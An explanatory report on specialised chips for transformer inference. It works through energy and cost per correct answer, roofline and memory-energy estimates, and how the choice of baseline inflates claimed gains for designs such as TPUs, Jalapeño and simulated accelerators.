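# Specialised chips for transformer models and what they do to the cost and energy of a given accuracy

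## What is being compared, and in which units

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, including those in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies run transformers on accelerators, which in this report means any chips built mainly for neural network arithmetic. Accelerators range from graphics processing units (GPUs), which can run almost any program that splits into many parallel pieces, to chips whose circuitry contains the weights of one model. Designers narrow what a chip can do in the hope of getting more correct answers per dollar and per unit of electricity. Published estimates of that gain run from about twofold to more than fiftyfold, sometimes for the same pair of chips, and much of the spread comes from calculating the gain with different ratios.

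### What a transformer computes when it answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one. The model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers and 70 billion weights. The weights are numbers that the developer set during training. Nearly all the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies the token's list by large tables of weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token.

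A layer has two parts. In the attention part, the model derives three shorter lists of numbers from each token, called its query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to average the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. This lets the model use a name from several pages earlier when it processes a pronoun. The other part, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately and usually holds most of the weights. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one.

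Answering a request takes two phases. In prefill the model processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory and use it for every token of the prompt. Arithmetic usually sets the pace. In decode the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, and Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, points out that every new token requires a full pass over the weights. Memory traffic then usually sets the pace. (Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their feed-forward blocks for any one token, which cuts the arithmetic, though all the blocks still have to sit in memory.)

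Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, so the system stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this cache to a private notebook. Each request has its own, which grows by one entry per token, and the chip rereads all of it at every step. The cache's size in bytes is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number. For Llama 3 70B, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte, per token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put the total at 1.3 GB for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for 128,000, compared with 140 GB for the weights.

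Operators reduce the decode problem by batching, which means the chip serves many requests together and reads the weights once for all of them. The number of requests is the batch size. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations performed per byte moved from memory. With one request and two-byte weights, it is about 1. Nvidia's H100 GPU can perform roughly 990 trillion operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it needs nearly 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. A batch of 100 raises the intensity of the weight multiplications about a hundredfold. It doesn't raise the intensity of attention, because each request has its own key-value cache, the stored attention data for its earlier tokens. These caches also take up memory. *PipeMax* (2026) gives about 133 GB for 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each on the mid-sized model Qwen3-32B, well over the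 H100's 80 GB.

Batching also makes text appear more slowly for each user, because a step with more requests takes longer. The speed one user sees, in tokens per second, is called interactivity, and an operator can nearly always trade it against total output.

### Degrees of specialisation

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, devotes much of its area to running any program quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU) gives up some of that general-purpose speed to run thousands of simple threads in parallel. Modern data-centre GPUs also contain matrix units (Nvidia calls them Tensor Cores) and sit beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a large stacked memory with a very wide connection to the processor.

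Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium keep a programmable matrix engine but leave out graphics and most other functions. In a TPU, this engine is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, which reduces trips to memory. Such chips can both train and serve models, and they run many different ones. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) caution in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that the advantage shrinks when the work departs from the shapes the designers assumed.

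Jalapeño, which OpenAI (2026) designed with the chip company Broadcom and unveiled in June 2026, is also built for inference (running a finished model) and not for training. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI therefore still depends heavily on Nvidia and others. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson (2026) wrote in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that nobody had designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. Google announced an inference version of its TPU, the 8i, three months later. Although Jalapeño is limited to inference, it accepts a broad range of models. The analysts Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, call it a "generalized" inference chip, and OpenAI's engineers showed them the video game Doom running on it.

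Groq and Cerebras chips hold the weights in SRAM, small and very fast memory on the processor itself, which avoids fetching them from HBM. A Groq chip has only about 230 MB of SRAM, and Patel and Singh count about 576 chips to serve a 70-billion-weight model. Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer and gets 44 GB. According to Ma and Patterson, models outgrew even this, and both companies later had to add external memory. The hardware is unusual, but an owner can still load a different model onto either chip.

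The last step is the hardwired chip, whose weights nobody can replace. Taalas, a Toronto start-up that AMD agreed to buy in August 2026 (AMD, 2026), built its HC1 around one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic, describes a design that merges storage and computation on one chip and needs no HBM. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the chip runs only that model. The owner can still change the context length and attach low-rank adapters, which are small extra matrices that adjust the model's behaviour. Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality, because the HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits. Quantisation means storing or computing a model's values in fewer bits than the developer used to train it.

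GPUs have also become more specialised. In Peake's chronology, Nvidia added Tensor Cores in 2017, a "Transformer Engine" with an 8-bit number format (FP8) in 2022 and a 4-bit format (FP4) in 2024. Its H200 kept the arithmetic of the H100 and changed only the memory, which Patel and Singh interpret as an upgrade aimed at decode. In a 2018 lecture, the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson cited an 80-fold gain in energy efficiency for Google's first TPU over a CPU. A GPU of 2026 already contains much of what made that TPU efficient, so the difference between a GPU and a custom chip is one of degree. In this report, a specialised chip is an accelerator whose design gives up generality to run transformers, or one phase or one model, more cheaply.

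### From power and speed to a correct answer

Three formulas connect the quantities that chip makers publish with the ones a buyer cares about.

- Energy per token = power ÷ tokens per second.
- Cost per token = cost per chip-hour ÷ tokens per hour.
- Energy per correct answer = energy per token × tokens per answer ÷ share of answers correct.

A watt is a joule per second, so the first formula gives joules. The industry often quotes its inverse as tokens per second per megawatt, which Shan and colleagues note is tokens per joule in other units. In the second formula, the cost per chip-hour should be the total cost of ownership (purchase, power, buildings and operation) spread over the system's life. Replacing energy with cost in the third formula gives the cost per correct answer.

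Dividing by the share correct follows an argument in Erol, El and colleagues' *Cost-of-Pass* (2025). If a model solves a problem with probability R on each independent attempt, it needs 1/R attempts on average, so if each attempt costs C, the expected cost of a solution is C/R. When R is zero, the model cannot solve the problem and the cost is infinite. An average over a whole test hides this. A model that always solves three quarters of the problems and never solves the rest averages 75%, but retrying will not solve the remaining quarter.

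The following numbers are invented. Chip A is a GPU. Chip B is a specialised chip running a more heavily compressed version of the same model, and this version makes more mistakes and writes longer answers.

| | Chip A | Chip B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 1,000 W | 500 W |
| Output, all users together | 2,000 tokens/s | 5,000 tokens/s |
| Cost per chip-hour | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| Energy per token | 0.5 J | 0.1 J |
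| Cost per million tokens | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share correct | 80% | 60% |
| Energy per correct answer | 625 J | 250 J |
| Cost per thousand correct answers | $0.63 | $0.50 |

B uses a fifth of the energy per token, but its energy advantage falls to 2.5 times per correct answer. Its cost advantage falls from 2.5 times per token to 1.25 times per correct answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) makes the same criticism of real price lists, in which vendors quote dollars per million tokens even though the bill depends on how long the answers are and how often they are right.

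Energy savings and cost savings can also differ because electricity is a small part of the cost. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared four GPU platforms at matched output. The hardware cost roughly $24,000 to $34,000 at second-hand prices, and its electricity cost $500 to $1,700 a year. These figures are only illustrative because they exclude cooling and host computers, but with numbers like these, a chip that cut electricity use tenfold would cut total cost by far less than tenfold.

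None of the inputs is a fixed property of a chip. Energy per token varies with batch size and with the lengths of the prompt and answer. Yang and Armour found that the last tokens of long answers took 2.0 to 4.9 times the energy of the first. The result also depends on which equipment is measured. Yang and Armour also cite production figures from Google in which total serving energy was about 1.7 times that of the active accelerators alone. Estimates made without measuring power can be off by much more. *Token Arena* (2026) applies the third formula to a Cerebras system using its rated power, and gets 6.5 joules per token if the whole wafer's power is assigned to one stream of text, or 0.18 joules if many streams share it. The 0.18 figure gives about 670 joules per correct answer, but the benchmark's headline value is 6.2 after a further adjustment for batch size.

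### Why accuracy has to stay fixed

"Twice as accurate per joule" has no settled meaning, because accuracy, unlike joules and dollars, has neither a natural zero nor equal steps. A score of 80 per cent on a test of school arithmetic describes a very different ability from 80 per cent on a mathematics olympiad. A rise from 90 to 95 per cent halves the errors, while a rise from 50 to 55 per cent removes a tenth of them.

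Dividing the score by the energy can favour settings that get few answers right. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates this ratio for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with different allowances of reasoning tokens. The ratio peaks at 46.8 percentage points per kilojoule, when the model gets 14 per cent right. At 38 per cent right it has dropped to 25.8, below the 33.7 of a setting that gets only 3 per cent right. A buyer who chose by this ratio would pick the 14 per cent setting over the 38 per cent one, although it solves fewer than half as many problems. Energy per correct answer is the inverse of this ratio, so it has the same weakness whenever the settings being compared differ in accuracy.

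For this reason, Yang and Armour reject the ratio and instead ask for the least energy that any configuration needs to reach a given score. One 30-billion-weight model, writing out its reasoning first, scored 77.6 on their tests and used 1,307 watt-hours. Another, answering directly on the same GPU, scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours. The choice of model alone changed energy use by a factor of 27, more than most claimed gains from new hardware, so if a chip comparison also changes the model without saying so, its result may mostly reflect the model. The score also depends on how many tokens the tester allows. Yang and Armour reran four reasoning models, and the one that came last on AIME at a limit of 32,000 tokens came first at the highest limit.

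The usable measure is therefore an equal-accuracy comparison, which compares the cost or energy of systems whose answers are equally good. This is easy when both chips run the same model in the same number format, because their accuracy is then the same. When one chip runs a compressed model that scores lower, the comparison also requires finding out how much the other would use at that lower score. In the invented example, suppose a smaller model on chip A also gets 60 per cent right, using 1,000 tokens per answer at 0.2 joules each. Chip A then needs 333 joules per correct answer against B's 250, which is a third more, whereas B's advantage per token was fivefold.

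### Four meanings of a tenfold gain

The plainest meaning of a tenfold improvement is ten times better than a GPU of the same year, running the same model and giving equally good answers. This comparison isolates the gain from specialisation, provided the two chips really are contemporaries. Shan and colleagues call it "somewhat incomplete and unfair" to compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, because the newer Rubin GPUs use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and reach customers before it does.

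A forecaster may instead mean ten times better than today's hardware by some later year, in which case general progress in chips counts towards the total. If GPUs improve fourfold by 2031 and a specialised chip of that year is 2.5 times better than they are, it is ten times better than today's GPUs but only 2.5 times better than the GPUs available then. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price-performance of hardware improves about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes nearly nine years.

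Some tenfold gains hold only at one chosen speed per user. GPUs are least efficient when they serve few users very fast, so a comparison at high speed per user favours a chip designed for small batches. On the open model gpt-oss, Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño produced nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt as Nvidia's GB200 at the GB200's point of highest output, and more than fifty times as many at the point where the GB200 served a single request. Either ratio can be the relevant one, depending on how much users will pay for speed.

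Finally, some of the gain may come from better models and software. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year through the combined effect of competition, hardware and algorithms. For open models, they estimated that algorithms contributed about threefold a year. Combined with 1.3-fold from hardware, that gives a tenfold gain in under two years, mostly from algorithms rather than chips. The algorithmic estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75 on one science test.

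Software also affects comparisons that appear to measure only hardware. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass, which Shan and colleagues say cuts the cost per token three- to fivefold. Their Nvidia results include speculative decoding but their Jalapeño results do not, so even a ratio between two chips running the same model depends on how developed each maker's software was at the time of the test.

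## Calculations from physics: where the energy and time of a token go

An accelerator uses energy to do arithmetic, to move numbers to and from the arithmetic units, and to keep idle circuits powered. Engineers have measured or estimated how much energy each of these takes, so they can roughly estimate what a given kind of specialisation could save before building the chip. These energies are usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

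### Energy per operation

Many of these estimates start from a table that the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for the 45-nanometre manufacturing process, which is several generations old. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) reproduces it:

| Operation | Energy at 45 nm |
| --- | --- |
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 pJ |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 pJ |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 pJ |
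| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 pJ |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 pJ |
| 64-bit read from an 8 KB cache | 10 pJ |
| 64-bit read from a 1 MB cache | 100 pJ |
| 64-bit read from DRAM | 1,300–2,600 pJ |

DRAM is ordinary main memory, and HBM is a stacked form of it. A 64-bit read delivers four 16-bit numbers, so fetching one number takes 325 to 650 pJ, while multiplying it and adding the result to a running total takes 1.5 pJ. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) gives similar figures and also covers very small memories. Reading 16 bits takes 0.12 pJ from a register file of 16 numbers, which is less than the 0.18 pJ an integer addition takes. It takes 11 pJ from an SRAM of about 32,000 numbers and 640 pJ from DRAM.

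Most of the difference comes from distance. A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) puts the energy of moving data inside an HBM die at 0.2 pJ per bit per millimetre. It cites earlier work in which moving bits within the stack takes 74 per cent of HBM's energy when a chip reads long runs of data.

Newer manufacturing processes have lowered the energy needed both for arithmetic and for moving data. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit floating-point operation, 0.6 pJ to carry one bit across a chip and about 5 pJ to read one bit from DRAM. For HBM, Adiletta and colleagues use 3.44 pJ per bit, and Ralph Wittig of AMD gave about 3.5 at a Stanford panel in January 2026. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*,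 Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a read-heavy test program on three of Nvidia's H200 GPUs. The memory drew 248 watts while delivering 4.52 trillion bytes a second, which works out at 6.9 pJ per bit, about twice the other two HBM figures. Their model of the next generation, HBM4, gives 6.2 to 6.7 pJ at one voltage setting, so the figure won't fall much soon.

The lower numbers probably leave out some of the power that the GPU's own meter includes. Energy use also depends on the data, because a wire uses energy when its value changes. When Olgun and colleagues ran a small Llama model on older HBM2 chips with random data, they measured 4.2 watts, while a power model based on published current values predicted 2.2 watts. The calculations below use the measured 6.9 pJ. Using 3.44 pJ instead would halve the memory figures.

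At 6.9 pJ per bit, fetching a 16-bit weight from HBM takes about 110 pJ and using it takes about 0.3 pJ, a ratio of nearly 370. The ratio in Horowitz's table was between 217 and 433, so it has hardly changed in a decade. *Energy-Efficient Software–Hardware Co-Design for Machine Learning* (Vahdatpour and Zhang, 2026) equates the energy of a DRAM access to that of about 200 multiply-and-add operations, and the energy of an SRAM access to that of about 10.

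### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Data movement limits speed as well as energy. The standard way to estimate the limit is the roofline model:

attainable operations per second = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

On a graph of speed against intensity, this appears as a rising slope followed by a flat section. Speed is limited by how fast memory supplies data until the slope ends, and after that by the arithmetic units. For an H100, the slope ends at the ratio worked out earlier, nearly 300 operations per byte. Patel and Singh compare representative data-centre accelerators with a line at about the same ratio, and the SRAM-based chips from Groq and Cerebras lie off their chart.

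Suppose a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte (8 bits), and the chip does its arithmetic in 16 bits. Each weight takes part in two operations per token.

In prefill, a prompt of 1,000 tokens requires 2,000 operations per byte of weights. That is far above the meeting point, so an H100 could in principle run at its peak compute rate and finish in about 0.14 seconds, and more memory bandwidth wouldn't make it faster.

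Decoding for a single user takes 2 operations per byte read. At 3.35 trillion bytes a second, that allows 6.7 trillion operations a second, less than 1 per cent of the peak. Reading the 70 GB of weights for each token takes 21 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 48 tokens a second however fast the arithmetic units are. With 64 requests, the weight multiplications reach 128 operations per byte and 43 per cent of the peak. At about 148 requests they reach the peak, and every further request lengthens the step.

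During decode, memory bandwidth limits attention at any batch size. In Llama 3 70B, 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads, so attention performs 8 operations per byte read from a 16-bit cache and can use less than 3 per cent of an H100's arithmetic capacity.

Adiletta and colleagues tested this account by running a 70-billion-weight Llama model on four H100s, with 32 requests, prompts of about 16,000 tokens and answers of about 2,000. The GPUs drew 90 per cent of their rated power in prefill and 34 per cent in decode, as expected if their arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode. But they used only 32 per cent of their peak memory bandwidth in decode, whereas the roofline implies that memory should be busy all the time.

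### A 70-billion-parameter model at three batch sizes

Reading every weight of the same model once means moving 560 billion bits, which takes 3.8 J of energy at 6.9 pJ per bit. The arithmetic for one token takes 140 billion operations. Adiletta and colleagues measured about 1 pJ per 16-bit operation on an H100 running large matrix multiplications, counting the power of the whole GPU, so the arithmetic takes 0.14 J. The operations alone, at 0.15 pJ each, would take only 0.02 J.

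Batching divides only the energy of reading the weights among the sequences in the batch. For a context of about 4,000 tokens, reading the 1.3 GB KV cache once adds 0.07 J.

| Energy per token | Batch size 1 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the weights | 3.84 J | 0.060 J | 0.0075 J |
| Arithmetic | 0.14 J | 0.14 J | 0.14 J |
| Reading the KV cache | 0.07 J | 0.07 J | 0.07 J |
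| Total | 4.05 J | 0.27 J | 0.22 J |
| Gain if reading weights cost nothing | 19× | 1.3× | 1.04× |

A chip that stored its weights on the processor and used no energy to read them would cut energy use by about 95 per cent at batch size 1, less than 25 per cent at 64, and about 3 per cent at 512. GPU operators already get most of this saving by serving many users at once. On-chip weights still save much energy only when batches are small, for instance because users pay for speed or there are few users.

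At a context length of 128,000 tokens, the cache is 42.9 GB, and reading it takes about 2.4 J for every token written, at any batch size. The weights then account for about 2 per cent of the energy at batch size 64, so a chip that holds weights in SRAM and leaves the cache in outside memory would save almost no energy in that case. *TokenStack* (2026), a design that computes inside the memory stack, targets the cache because off-chip memory access is the largest item in its breakdown of attention energy.

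The table leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which adds about 8 per cent to the arithmetic row at 4,000 tokens and much more at long contexts. It also ignores the links between chips, although 512 caches of 1.3 GB take up nearly 700 GB, too much for any single GPU. The arithmetic figure includes everything on the GPU, whereas the memory figures cover only the memory, and this difference is large at small batches.

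### Energy that grows with time

A GPU that is waiting for data still powers its clocks, caches and idle arithmetic units. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) divides the H100's rated 700 watts by its peak bandwidth and gets 26.1 pJ per bit. Decode measurements by Adiletta and colleagues give nearly the same figure. The board drew 34 per cent of its rated power while using 32 per cent of its bandwidth, or about 28 pJ per bit read, which is roughly four times what the memory itself should need. If this figure held at batch size 1, a token from the 70-billion-weight model would take about 15.5 J rather than 4 J.

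Three other estimates suggest that memory accounts for a third to a half of decode energy on a GPU-like chip. Adiletta and colleagues cite 30 to 50 per cent. In *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026), which models memory cubes mounted on top of a processor, memory draws at most 33 per cent of the power in decode and 6 per cent in prefill. The third estimate comes indirectly from *TokenJoule* (2026), which models a 235-billion-weight model on GPUs with different memories. At small batches, HBM gives 12 to 15 per cent more tokens per joule than GDDR7, a graphics memory that needs 1.4 times the energy per bit. This implies that memory access takes around a third of the total energy.

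Faster memory saves energy mostly by letting the rest of the chip finish sooner. In *Upright DRAM on Logic*, the memory cubes use almost the same energy per token as conventional HBM (43.9 against 44.7 millijoules), but the whole system uses 13 per cent less energy per token, mainly because the processor runs for less time.

Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, turned this into a formula that adds a constant to three terms, which are proportional to the weight bytes, cache bytes and time per token respectively. They fitted it to three models on two generations of Nvidia GPUs, and it predicted the average energy of settings left out of the fit to within 3.73 per cent. Each set of coefficients holds only for one combination of model, GPU and software. The formula also needs the measured time as an input, so a designer cannot use it to predict how fast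 a new chip will run.

Batching still reduces the energy per token when the estimate includes the whole board. At 28 pJ per bit, reading the weights takes 0.24 J per token at batch size 64 and 0.03 J at 512, while reading the 4,000-token cache takes 0.3 J at either size.

### Savings by mechanism

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967 for speed, applies equally to energy. If a design reduces a share f of the energy by a factor s, the overall gain is

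1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

If memory takes a third of the energy, eliminating that third improves overall energy efficiency 1.5-fold, as long as nothing else changes. The *Dark Memory* paper applies the same reasoning to accelerators in general. They can improve some applications 10- to 1,000-fold, but only where the main memory and caches stay mostly idle, because an accelerator doesn't reduce the energy those use.

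**Instruction overhead.** A conventional processor fetches and decodes an instruction and reads its operands from registers for every few operations. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) identifies this overhead as the main use of energy in matrix multiplication on a CPU. Google reduced the overhead per operation more than tenfold with a systolic array of 256 by 256 multipliers, which uses each fetched value more than 100 times. GPUs already achieve much of this saving, because one instruction to their matrix units starts a whole block of multiplications. The remaining saving is at most the difference between the 1 pJ that an H100 uses per operation at full load and the 0.15 pJ that the operation itself needs. Eliminating that difference would make prefill nearly seven times more efficient, but no design can do so, because numbers still have to reach the multipliers. In decode at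 batch size 1, the arithmetic and its overhead together use under 4 per cent of the 4 J, so simpler instructions would save very little.

**Caches and scheduling.** A cache predicts which data a program will need next and uses energy to check whether the prediction was right. Matrix multiplication is regular enough not to need this prediction. *TPU Deep Dive* (henryhmko, 2025) explains how Google's compiler plans memory accesses before the program runs, so the chip can use plain buffers instead of relying on caches. This saving is part of the same gap between 1 and 0.15 pJ, so a designer can't count it twice. The approach is also less flexible, since a new input shape can require another compilation and a systolic array uses cycles multiplying zeros that a more flexible chip might skip. Data must still travel across the chip, and Adiletta and colleagues note that the H100 scatters memory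 addresses across its large die, which lengthens the average path from memory to arithmetic unit.

**Wide number formats.** Narrower numbers take less energy to compute with and to move. In Horowitz's table, an 8-bit integer multiplication and addition together use 0.23 pJ, compared with 1.5 pJ in 16-bit floating point and 4.6 pJ in 32-bit. Memory energy falls in proportion to the number of bits. At batch size 1, nearly all of the saving comes from memory. *Any-Rate* (2026), a paper on a compression method, estimates that computation takes at most 0.2 per cent of the energy per token on a small accelerator with external memory, or 0.6 per cent including the extra steps of decompression. In the 70-billion-weight example, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights would save 1.9 J of the 4 J at batch size 1 and 0.03 J of the 0.27 J at batch size 64. Current GPUs support 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, so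 a specialised chip gains on them here only if it uses even narrower formats or handles the conversion more efficiently. Narrow formats can also reduce accuracy.

**Weight movement.** Designers can reduce the energy needed to move weights by placing memory closer to the processor. Wittig's slides give about 12 pJ per bit for memory elsewhere on the circuit board, 3.5 for HBM and 0.2 for memory bonded directly to the processor. At the same panel, Sudeep Bhoja of d-Matrix, a chip start-up, reported 0.35 pJ per bit from a test chip with a processor stacked on DRAM. The 0.2 and 0.35 figures probably cover the connection between the layers, not reading the memory cells.

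Reading weights from SRAM also takes energy. If each bit had to cross the chip at 0.6 pJ, one pass over 70 billion 8-bit weights would take 0.34 J, and the gain at batch size 1 would be about sevenfold instead of nineteenfold. Placing each multiplier beside its own weights avoids most of that distance, and a hardwired chip does this most fully. All of these designs still need energy for the arithmetic and the KV cache.

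Efficient memory can also increase the energy used per token if its capacity is small, because it limits the batch size. In *TokenJoule*, HBM produces more tokens per joule than GDDR7 when each user receives more than 20 tokens a second. Below that speed, GDDR7 produces up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM, because operators can attach more of it to each GPU and serve larger batches. By the same reasoning, SRAM is at a disadvantage because its capacity is far smaller.

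**Fixed delays between cores.** A GPU has to wait for software to launch each piece of work, and chips that share a model have to exchange results in every layer. One layer of the example model holds 875 MB of weights, which one H100 reads in 261 microseconds and eight H100s sharing the layer read in 33. If launching and exchanging took another 30 microseconds, the eight chips' memory would sit idle nearly half the time. The 30 microseconds is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since Adiletta and colleagues describe these delays as often about as long as the reads, which take tens of microseconds. Their tests found that an H100 reaches full bandwidth only on pieces of work larger than about 1 GB, so splitting a model more finely or compressing it leaves more of the bandwidth unused.

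Fixed delays add to the time-related part of the energy. A specialised chip can reduce them by planning all transfers in advance, or by starting each memory, arithmetic and communication operation as soon as its data arrive. Delays outside the chip remain. *Upright DRAM on Logic* assumes that the host computer needs 4 milliseconds per step, which leaves the fast memory idle 71 per cent of the time. Halving the host's time raises the energy saving from 13 to 18 per cent.

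Together, these mechanisms give a rough ceiling on the gain for a busy server. At batch size 512 and a 4,000-token context, the example uses 0.22 J per token. A chip that used only 0.15 pJ per operation, and kept weights and cache in HBM, would use 0.10 J, a 2.2-fold gain. If it also read all its memory at 0.35 pJ per bit, it would use about 0.025 J, a gain of nearly ninefold. The gain stays below tenfold at equal number formats even though this chip has no instructions, no wires between its memory and its multipliers, and no idle circuits. At batch size 1 the equivalent gain is about 18-fold, and more against a GPU that wastes as much time as the one Adiletta and colleagues measured. The ninefold figure also assumes a GPU at its best, whereas a real one wastes something even at batch size 512.

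### Utilisation, software and price

The calculation assumes that every bit arrives on time and every multiplier has work. Real hardware falls short of this by an amount that has to be measured. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates memory energy as the number of bits times the energy per bit times an inefficiency factor, fitted to measured results, that accounts for stalls, contention and similar losses. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* shows how much an estimate can depend on the interpretation of such a factor. It estimates 105 kilowatt-hours for a record of work by AI programming agents. Assuming instead that cache reads use 26.1 pJ per bit lowers the total to 33.3 kilowatt-hours if one fitted factor represents extra energy per read, but only to 98.1 if it represents extra reads.

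Software causes many of these losses. Xu and colleagues explain that a GPU can spend much of its energy moving intermediate results in and out of memory when the software doesn't merge consecutive operations. If a new model contains an operation that a custom chip doesn't support, the host computer has to perform it, and the transfers back and forth reduce the saving. We can't predict from a table of energy per operation how good a start-up's compiler will be two years after its first chip.

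In this example, the price of a token depends much more on chip time than on energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 4 J per token in the batch-size-1 example cost about 11 cents per million tokens. An H100 producing 48 tokens a second makes about 173,000 tokens an hour, so at the invented $3.60 per chip-hour used earlier, a million tokens would cost about $21. A design that produced ten times as many tokens per hour at the same hourly cost would save about $19 per million tokens, even if each token took as much energy as before.

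The hourly cost depends on manufacturing. Adiletta and colleagues propose a version of HBM with much less capacity. They estimate that it would use 2.4 times less energy per bit and cost 1.81 times as much per gigabyte, but offer five times the bandwidth per dollar. Whether a memory maker would sell it at that price depends on volumes and contracts.

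## Simulated designs and company demonstrations

Designers of specialised chips often report gains of hundreds or thousands of times, far more than the roughly ninefold ceiling calculated above for a busy server. Many of these designs exist only in simulation, and where a chip does exist, its maker has usually run the tests. Simulation introduces errors, but most of the excess comes from the baseline, the machine that the designer compares the new chip with.

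### How the baseline makes the multiple

Shashank (2026), in *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)*, estimates that a small chip design called TFA uses 4.3 millijoules per token, while a laptop CPU uses 12.7 joules. That ratio of 2,974 is among the largest published. The test used t5-small, a model with 60 million weights, to translate English into French.

The CPU ran a program written with NumPy, a general mathematics library, in 64-bit floating-point numbers, and produced 5.13 tokens a second. Shashank couldn't read the processor's power meter and assumed it drew 65 watts, which gives the 12.7 joules per token. A 64-bit weight takes eight times the memory of one of TFA's 8-bit weights, and hardly anyone who cared about electricity would run a finished model this way. Shashank allows for a tenfold gain from a well-optimised 8-bit program, which leaves a ratio of about 300. The energy comparison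 includes only the CPU and not other 8-bit accelerators, which a buyer choosing hardware for a small device would want to see.

The 4.3 millijoules is also an estimate. Shashank divided an expected power of 3 watts by a projected 704 tokens a second at a clock speed of 1 GHz, and made the power estimate before synthesis, the step that turns a design's code into logic gates. Neither figure in the comparison includes the energy used by main memory, which Shashank puts at up to 1 millijoule per token, assuming about 1.9 picojoules per bit. At the 12 picojoules per bit that Wittig's slides give for memory elsewhere on the circuit board, reading TFA's 38.6 MB per token would take 3.7 millijoules and nearly double its total.

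Shashank also took the smallest version of TFA through a complete layout in an old 130-nanometre process, where it reached 5.76 MHz. At that speed it would produce about 0.7 tokens a second, fewer than the CPU. Shashank blames the old process, arithmetic circuits not yet tuned for speed, and memories built from general logic cells, and still expects a reworked design in a modern process to reach 1 GHz. The simulation is much better evidence of the design's correctness than of its speed, because its output matched a software model byte for byte over 37.9 MB.

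*Systolic Array-based Architecture for Low-Bit Integerized Vision Transformers* (Lin and Shah, 2025) compares two GPUs with an accelerator for transformers that classify images. The accelerator runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. It performed 4.47 times as many operations per joule as Nvidia's GTX 1080, a 2016 GPU made in a similar 16-nanometre process, but only 20 per cent more than the RTX 5090, from 2025. The comparison with the GTX 1080 separates the effect of the design from that of progress in manufacturing, but it also leaves out nine years of improvements in GPU design, including the matrix units.

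Even the 20 per cent depends on what counts as an operation. The FPGA multiplies 3-bit integers, while the GPU ratings are for floating-point arithmetic, a comparison that Lin and Shah call "not entirely fair". Their figures imply a rating of about 104 trillion operations a second for the RTX 5090, which is the rate of its ordinary 32-bit units. Its matrix units do 8-bit arithmetic roughly eight times as fast, and on that rating the GPU would be more than six times as efficient as the FPGA. In other respects the comparison favours the GPUs. Their ratings are theoretical peaks, whereas the FPGA's figure is the rate it sustains, about a third of its peak, and an FPGA uses more energy than a fixed chip with the same circuits. The accelerator handles only part of the attention calculation and leaves the rest of the model to other hardware.

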